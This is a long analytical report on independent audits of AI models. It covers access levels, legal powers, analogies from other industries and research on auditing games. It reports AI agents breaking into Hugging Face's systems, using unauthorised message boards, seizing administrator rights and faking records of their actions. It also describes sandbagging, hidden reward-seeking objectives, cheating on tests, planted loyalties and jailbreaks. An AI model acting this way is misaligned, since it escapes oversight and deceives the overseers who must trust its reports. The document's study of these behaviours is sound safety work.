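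According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. With GPT-5.5, by contrast, AISI never confirmed that OpenAI's later changes had fixed the jailbreak. Auditors can't tell whether their old results still apply after an update unless they can repeat the tests.

How much an update weakens those results depends on what changed. Suppose an auditor has run 10,000 clean tests and the developer then replaces a filter. If the auditor has time for only 1,000 new tests, all clean, the new results alone are consistent with as many as 300,000 failures in 100 million uses, ten times as many as before. The auditor could also count some of the earlier tests, but only with good reason to think the new filter would treat those inputs the same way.

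New tools can matter as much as new filters. A chatbot that could only describe how to delete a company's files might delete them once it has access to them. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including its instructions and tools, and raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A customer or an attacker could make similar improvements after an audit, without the developer changing anything.

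Developers may also relax a safeguard on purpose. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to limit access to known users. If Anthropic then allows this work for approved users, a certificate stating that Fable 5 refuses it would be wrong for those users, even if the decision to approve them was sensible.

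The standard can change too. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are developing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (including other AI models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak's rating could therefore fall if a competitor released a more capable model, or rise if someone posted the jailbreak online.

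Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A reader who treats these as the same result could miss a universal jailbreak that scored below "critical", for example because it was very hard to use.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability in real traffic as a warning of how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. This would pick up kinds of prompts that the test set lacked. But the developer holds that traffic, so an auditor could use the method only if the developer shared the data or ran the calculation for them.

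## What auditors are allowed to see

According to Premise 3, gaps in auditors' knowledge result from limits set by other parties, usually the developer. A typical outside evaluator gets access to a nearly finished model through a programming interface for a week or a few weeks, under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that these developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

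A short testing window limits which methods evaluators can use as well as how many attempts they can make. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and familiar attacks, but they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window has a drawback too, because it gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

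### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term in detail. The code mentions three standards a developer might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
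|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; raw reasoning text; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; token probabilities; the filters' verdicts on each message | Internal activity and gradients; direct tests of the filters |
| Information | System prompt; risky topics in the training data; how the filters work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations; how the developer ran its internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
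| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Releases that depend on the evaluation's result |

An evaluator given only a week does not have level 1 access, whatever else the developer provides. Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum under the code and level 2 clearly within reach for leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no such company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

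OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known vulnerabilities, so the auditors who know least about a system's defences are probably private ones.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with a week can't use a thousand pages of documentation, and complete documentation may not reveal a hidden trigger in the weights. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team can't examine the work of a development role unless it includes an expert in that role.

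Some obstacles come from the model's behaviour rather than the developer's terms. Krywko also describes an experiment in which the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor whom the model recognises may therefore see slightly better behaviour than an anonymous attacker.

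### What each level of assurance supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show buyers how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. Buyers cannot judge this from a list of what the auditor received. The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could also report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Assurance | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
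|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions; some internal information | "In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access; internal records; interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
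| 3: high | Years; white-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | "The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

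Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

A hospital that reads "this model cannot help with cyberattacks" in a report on a three-week test should recognize that limited assurance cannot support such a strong claim. It should also check which scale the report uses. Limited assurance includes access to logits, for example, but the scale by Charnock and colleagues does not include it until level 3.

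### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

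The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

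About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that the researchers could not query, so they could read what it had done but not test whether it would do something worse in a new situation. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

The agreed period excluded relevant events before and after it. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The cutoff also made the evidence about the agreed period harder to verify. The researchers relied on a copy of the agents' main message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, so they could have altered earlier messages. The researchers thought this unlikely but couldn't check,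 because they had no transcripts from those later days.

The researchers' scope also excluded some of the questions that matter most to customers, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the planned fixes. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that an OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May. None of the seven questions covered why the company took until July to understand it. Customers have to turn to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for the company's account of why its safeguards failed. That report says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

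OpenAI used its right to redact the researchers' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Readers learn more from this than they would from an unexplained deletion, but they still can't judge the missing material themselves.

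#### How more data changed the findings

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much of the agents' activity these covered, they took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, which indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

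For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and this time found the exact action behind 93 and the probable source of six more. With the fuller set, they also learned that some agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their actions. Earlier drafts had not included this, although concealment was one of the seven questions.

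This is good evidence for premise 3, because the researchers and their questions stayed the same while their access improved. But OpenAI's choices were only one of the limits. After the first visit, the researchers had asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it, provided they could describe the gaps. Even with complete records, three people could not have read them all in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

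Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The objection is fair, although METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming and was free to publish the terms that critics now quote. The objection concerns how much the investigators knew compared with OpenAI. The investigators were very well informed compared with an outside attacker, who could not have seen any of the internal transcripts.

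### What the law gives auditors

Voluntary access terms matter less if an auditor or regulator can insist on better ones. The main laws differ in whether they grant access to the system itself.

| Law | Start | Who examines the company | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The model itself, as well as documents |
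| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | For some systems, a certification body | Documents and data first; the model only if these are not enough |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No outside auditor required | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No outside auditor required | Documents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | An audit is compulsory, but how much of the system auditors will see is less clear |

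The EU has the strongest power to inspect AI models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so it isn't available to a private auditor hired by a bank or a hospital.

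The Act's certification bodies, called notified bodies, deal with high-risk uses such as some biometric identification. They do not certify general-purpose chatbots as such. A notified body has a right to the training and test data, but gets access to the trained model only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance. The company seeking the certificate may generally choose its notified body.

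The American laws rely more on what companies report about themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how they assess their models, including any use of outside evaluators. New York's law also requires published frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Both laws require reports of certain incidents, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's narrow definition of an incident.

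Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could consist of reading policies and interviewing staff, or include months of attacks on the live product. Buyers will need to find out what the audit included before they rely on the result.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

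Auditors may also accept a narrow scope because it helps them get work. Suppose one firm asks for three months, access to the filters and freedom to publish, while a rival offers a two-week test through the public interface. If the developer chooses the auditor and either firm's report would satisfy its customers, the rival has an advantage.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit arrangements in nine industries. Drawing on earlier research, they write that auditors chosen by the firm they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe and information is sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies collect evidence alongside the operators' internal auditors and judge the result themselves. The study does not measure which arrangement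 works best.

Concern about future access can put pressure on auditors, as payment can. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. Its researchers still worried that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

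#### Certified payment terminals

A shop's payment terminal has to protect customers' PINs and card details. To get Visa's approval, a manufacturer had to meet one of several conditions, such as showing that planting a PIN-stealing device would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two approved models that were common in Britain and found that neither met any of these conditions.

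The designers had protected the bank's cryptographic keys fairly well. But the card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and card details without encryption, and the researchers could tap that connection with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle in the other. A thief could use these details to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card. The researchers demonstrated the attack for the BBC on a terminal from a London shop without setting off the tamper alarm.

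Drimer and colleagues had bought their terminals online for under $20 each. The laboratories that evaluated these terminals could have done the same, so restricted access does not explain why they missed the flaw. This counts against premise 3 as a general explanation. The researchers put much of the blame on incentives. The manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory, and would prefer one that was cheap and undemanding. The official bodies that licensed laboratories appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, and banks often held cardholders responsible for the resulting fraud.

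Another possible explanation is that the laboratories faced an impossible task. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. Even if the task was impossible, an independent laboratory should have failed the terminals or reported that the standard was unrealistic.

The wording of the approval was misleading too. One of the terminals was "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, but not "certified", which would have brought government oversight and a public report. Instead, the banks' trade association, APACS, had relied on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. APACS denied that the evaluation was defective. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods.

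Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward of $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of evaluation, for each vulnerability that an outsider found in a product. The bodies that license laboratories would pay it, which would give them a reason to discipline careless laboratories. The reward would also pay independent researchers to look for the flaws attackers look for.

#### Trust seals on websites

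Weak checks can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In the 2000s, TRUSTe issued privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (Edelman, 2006) used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare sites that had the seal with others in a list of more than 500,000 popular sites. It found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

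The seal could produce this result without making anyone less honest. Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites are dishonest. Dishonest sites gain more from reassuring visitors, so 20% of them apply for a seal, compared with 10% of honest ones. That makes 60 dishonest applicants and 970 honest ones. The certifier approves all the honest applicants.

| Dishonest applicants rejected | Untrustworthy sites among those with a seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without |
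|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 1,030 (5.8%) | 240 of 8,970 (2.7%) |
| Half | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 270 of 9,000 (3.0%) |
| Three-quarters | 15 of 985 (1.5%) | 285 of 9,015 (3.2%) |

In this example, visitors learn nothing from the seal if the certifier catches half the dishonest applicants, and the seal becomes a good sign only if the certifier catches more than half. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. Edelman's later paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), contrasts TRUSTe with a competitor, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and whose seal appeared to have some value.

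TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It said 12% of applicants failed to get a seal and every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not how many untrustworthy sites it let through. The two sides also measured different things, since TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy and SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

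There is no comparable evidence that AI developers who seek audits are less safe than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have invited a lot of outside testing, and their models were the two that FAR.AI could not jailbreak cheaply in 2026. This could change if a certificate became a routine condition of sale and developers could shop around for one that was easy to get.

### Relying on what developers disclose

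A developer might reply that auditors don't need to see everything, because its staff know the system best and a company that lies to an auditor risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Financial auditors also accept written statements from managers as part of their evidence. If OpenAI says that its filters block a certain kind of request, an auditor could reasonably start from that statement and spend their time elsewhere.

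An honest disclosure can still be badly incomplete. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts to mislead anyone, but they covered less than a third of the relevant activity. Tesla likewise told a court that it did not have crash data that its car had sent it. Outsiders discovered both gaps because they had a second source, the message board in OpenAI's case and the car's computer in Tesla's.

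Auditors can safely use a developer's disclosures when they can test a sample against evidence that the developer did not select. They can rerun some of the developer's internal tests, or send requests to the live product to see whether the filters behave as described. Brundage and colleagues expect this at moderate assurance and above, where auditors use company documents to guide their work but base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Auditors who cannot check a statement can still report it if they make clear that it is the company's claim.

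## Whether deeper access makes audits better

Premise 4 is that deeper access would let auditors find more. The investigators who visited OpenAI found more once they had fuller records, but that was one case, and they were reconstructing a past event. Researchers have also tested the premise by planting a flaw or a secret in a model and measuring how often auditors with different levels of access find it.

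### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues gave four main reasons why auditors need more than a model's answers. They reviewed existing research and did not compare audits themselves, so some of their reasons had better support than others.

| Reason for deeper access | What earlier research had shown | What was still argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | Gradients make attacks on image classifiers much more effective | That language models show a similar advantage |
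| Interpretation | Studying internal activity had exposed particular flaws | That it can establish the absence of a flaw in a large model |
| Retraining | A few harmful examples can undo a chatbot's safety training | That this also helps in auditing models that customers can't retrain |
| Background information | Reviews of public training datasets had found hateful and child-abuse material that others had missed | That documents and internal test results lead auditors to better tests |

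Gradients help less against chatbots than against image classifiers, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and calculate the effect but can't change a word slightly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that some of the most effective attacks are prompts written by people. They still want auditors to use both black-box and gradient-based attacks, because gradient searches often produce apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try.

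Interpretation could help an auditor work out why a model behaves well. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request because it recognises the danger, or only because it recognises the wording of a familiar test. Apollo Research, in its summary of the paper by Casper and colleagues, considers it better to know that a model "does the right thing for the right reason". But by 2024, researchers had thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks.

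Black-box tests have advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't depend on how a system works inside, so a bank could use the same test to compare two lending models with completely different designs. They also avoid some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaks.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested the value of access more directly in November 2026. They varied an auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task, and its number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the raw scores or probabilities behind those answers, then the activity of the model's hidden layers (its successive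 stages of calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model gives men an average 62% chance of repaying and women 54%, the gap is 0.08. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers at a time.

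With a reasonably large probe, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages accurately.

#### Detecting falsified answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes sent the auditor the model's response to a different input. Suppose an auditor asks how a lending model treats a particular applicant. The model rejects her, but the developer sends back its approval of a similar applicant, which looks plausible to the auditor.

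Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

With answers alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the query and computing budgets. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first added 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it retains the most information about the input, which makes it easier to detect that a response belongs to another applicant.

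Even with full access, the average rises to only about 0.69. A developer could also try to fake internal activity to match the false answer, although Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing the answer alone.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the probe's average AUROC.

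| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The benefit varied widely between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the text of the replies already gave 0.91. With Mistral's model, extra transcripts could also make up for missing hidden layers.

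The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. For one unfamiliar kind, it fell to about chance on two models. Extra transcripts often made results on unfamiliar lies worse, and extra access sometimes did too. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, but models can also lie without one.

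An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect from a product, so 0.67 may predict such a probe's performance in a real audit better than 0.99 does. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with only five inputs each, so we can infer little about chatbots from the exact numbers on those tasks.

### When queries are enough

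An auditor who can only query a small prediction model can still find serious errors in it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and others predicted an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

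OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which were flawed. It could send inputs to each model and run calculations on its predictions, but could not see its weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional program, written by researchers who knew what kinds of flaw to expect, found all 24 planted flaws.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model at all. A hospital that received such a report would still need someone to check each item.

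Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks to see whether this improved its descriptions of them. With the weights, its descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% without them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated networks. Once GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and access to the weights made no measurable difference.

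These networks had at most a few tens of thousands of weights, and the stroke models took 25 inputs. An auditor can come to understand such a model well by varying one input at a time. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that accepts any text, so the results support simple black-box audits for risk scores more than for language models.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Developers and auditors also worry about language models that conceal their objectives. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded it in training, whether or not its answers deserved them. Three of the four auditing teams discovered this objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and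 training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries did not.

The game therefore supports premise 4, but comparing four teams can't separate the effects of access to the weights, access to the training data, and the team's skill. Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents as the auditors. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, both interpretation tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning.

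#### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave less favourable results for white-box tools. It used 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. All had extra training to stop them confessing.

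The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
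| Chat, plus writing the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. When the auditor wrote its own prompts, the same three tools gave 34.5% to 35.0%, slightly worse than chat alone, so most of the benefit came from sending more varied prompts. The tools still mattered because they let the auditor use the model in ways that an ordinary chat window does not allow. A developer could offer these controls without sharing the weights.

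White-box tools helped with some targets. Five of them raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same group. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. For the hardest group, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points to the success rate with chat alone.

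The problem was partly the auditor's poor use of the tools. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. An interpretation tool gave the auditor a good clue by pointing to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A human expert or a stronger AI model might have understood the clue, so AuditBench probably underestimates what white-box access could offer a skilled auditor.

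The results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internal activity.

Comparing the model with an earlier version may also help auditors. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two methods that look for what additional training changed. One compares the two versions' weights, and the other compares their logits. The developers call the logit method black-box, but it needs grey-box access as this report uses the term.

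#### Hidden abilities and secret loyalties

A model might also underperform on a test, which would make it seem less dangerous than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which auditors from a joint project of AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic had to decide which of five models were hiding abilities. The auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three models that weren't hiding abilities and cleared one of the two that were.

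The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis showed that retraining on one correct example of the relevant task restored the full abilities of both deceptive models, but the auditors had run out of time to try this on every task. Retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Retraining was more reliable for measuring what a model could do than for deciding whether it had been deceptive.

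Background information can matter more than queries or weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions, even encouraging users to take harmful action on the politician's behalf. The three main models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions.

Five kinds of black-box test never detected the models' planted loyalty to a politician when the auditor didn't know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew what conditions activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model. Whoever planted the loyalty would know the name from the start, which puts an auditor without it at a disadvantage.

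Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven rated most concerning were ones that promoted it. When only one in 32 did, this was true of one of the three rated most concerning. These samples are tiny, and an attacker could write training data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, so their results don't show whether access to the weights would have helped.

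Early signs suggest that AI auditors may learn to get more information from a model's weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models had to identify a poisoned language model by reading its weights as text, without running it. On the easiest task, even the relatively small Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 23 times out of 28. But the researchers had told the AI models that one of the networks was poisoned, which a real auditor would not know.

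### Predicting what attackers will find

None of these experiments measured how well attackers would do against the same models. They show which auditors find a planted secret, and a team that is good at this might still miss a jailbreak that appears online a week after launch.

Che, Casper and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, after training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They tried five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows the highest scores for four of the removal methods on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%.

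| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

An auditor limited to prompts could reasonably conclude that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge, but altering the model would reveal that most of it was still there. Retraining was especially effective, and no retraining attack needed more than 16 training steps, so even an auditor with only a week could try it.

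On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then compared retraining with a private AISI prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and retraining did at least as well on 60 models. Retraining therefore gave a cautious estimate of what new prompts could recover in most cases, but it underestimated what the AISI attack could recover from the other five models.

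A cautious estimate can also be far too high. For representation rerouting, retraining recovered far more knowledge than any of the five prompt attacks. Attackers may never reach that additional knowledge if customers can't retrain the model and nobody steals the weights. Milder changes, such as deleting some of the weights or retraining on harmless text, were better indicators of which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Adding the results of attacks that altered the model modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83.

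The study tested one small model, without the filters and monitoring of a commercial product, against a handful of automated attacks rather than thousands of people with unlimited time. Retraining Claude Fable 5 might show that it retained some dangerous skill, but not whether a user could get a request for that skill past Anthropic's filters. None of these studies tested premise 4 against real attackers. To do that, researchers would have to give several audit teams different access to the same product before launch, then compare their reports with the jailbreaks that outsiders found afterwards.

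### Which questions need deeper access

The experiments support premise 4 for some audit questions but not for others.

| Audit question | What the auditor most needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups alike? | More queries, and enough computing power to analyse them |
| Does a small prediction model contain a serious error? | Queries and computing power |
| Are the answers supplied by the developer genuine? | Internal activity, or independent use of the public product |
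| Is a language model lying? | At least one hidden layer, and examples of many kinds of lie |
| Does the model retain dangerous knowledge? | Permission to retrain it |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Training data and a wide variety of prompts, with internal activity as a possible help |
| Is the launched system the one the auditor tested? | The final configuration and a record of later changes |

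Even where deeper access to the model helps, an auditor needs either time to test the finished product with its filters or reports from people who have attacked it.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could negotiate over access, queries and computing power together. If a developer refuses to share internal activity, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could accept more queries instead and lose very little. An auditor who suspects the developer of falsifying answers should refuse that offer, because in the experiment no number of queries raised detection above chance.

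## Controlled technical access for auditors

Premise 5 is that developers can give auditors deeper access without informing attackers. One objection is that whatever informs an auditor would also inform an attacker who got hold of it. If a developer gives an auditor its list of known jailbreaks and someone steals the auditor's laptop, the audit has made the product less safe. The harm from a leak depends on what was leaked and whether attackers could have found it anyway.

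### When secrecy protects a system

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its full description. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need to stay secret. Modern cryptographers follow this principle. Banks use public encryption methods, and if a key leaks, the bank replaces only the key.

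Cylance's antivirus software violated Kerckhoffs's principle, because it was safe only as long as attackers didn't know that it favoured files resembling a video game. A developer that followed the principle would design a chatbot's filters on the assumption that attackers know the rules. It could then show those rules to auditors at little risk.

Military experts tend to take the opposite view, as in the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that which side is right depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

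| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
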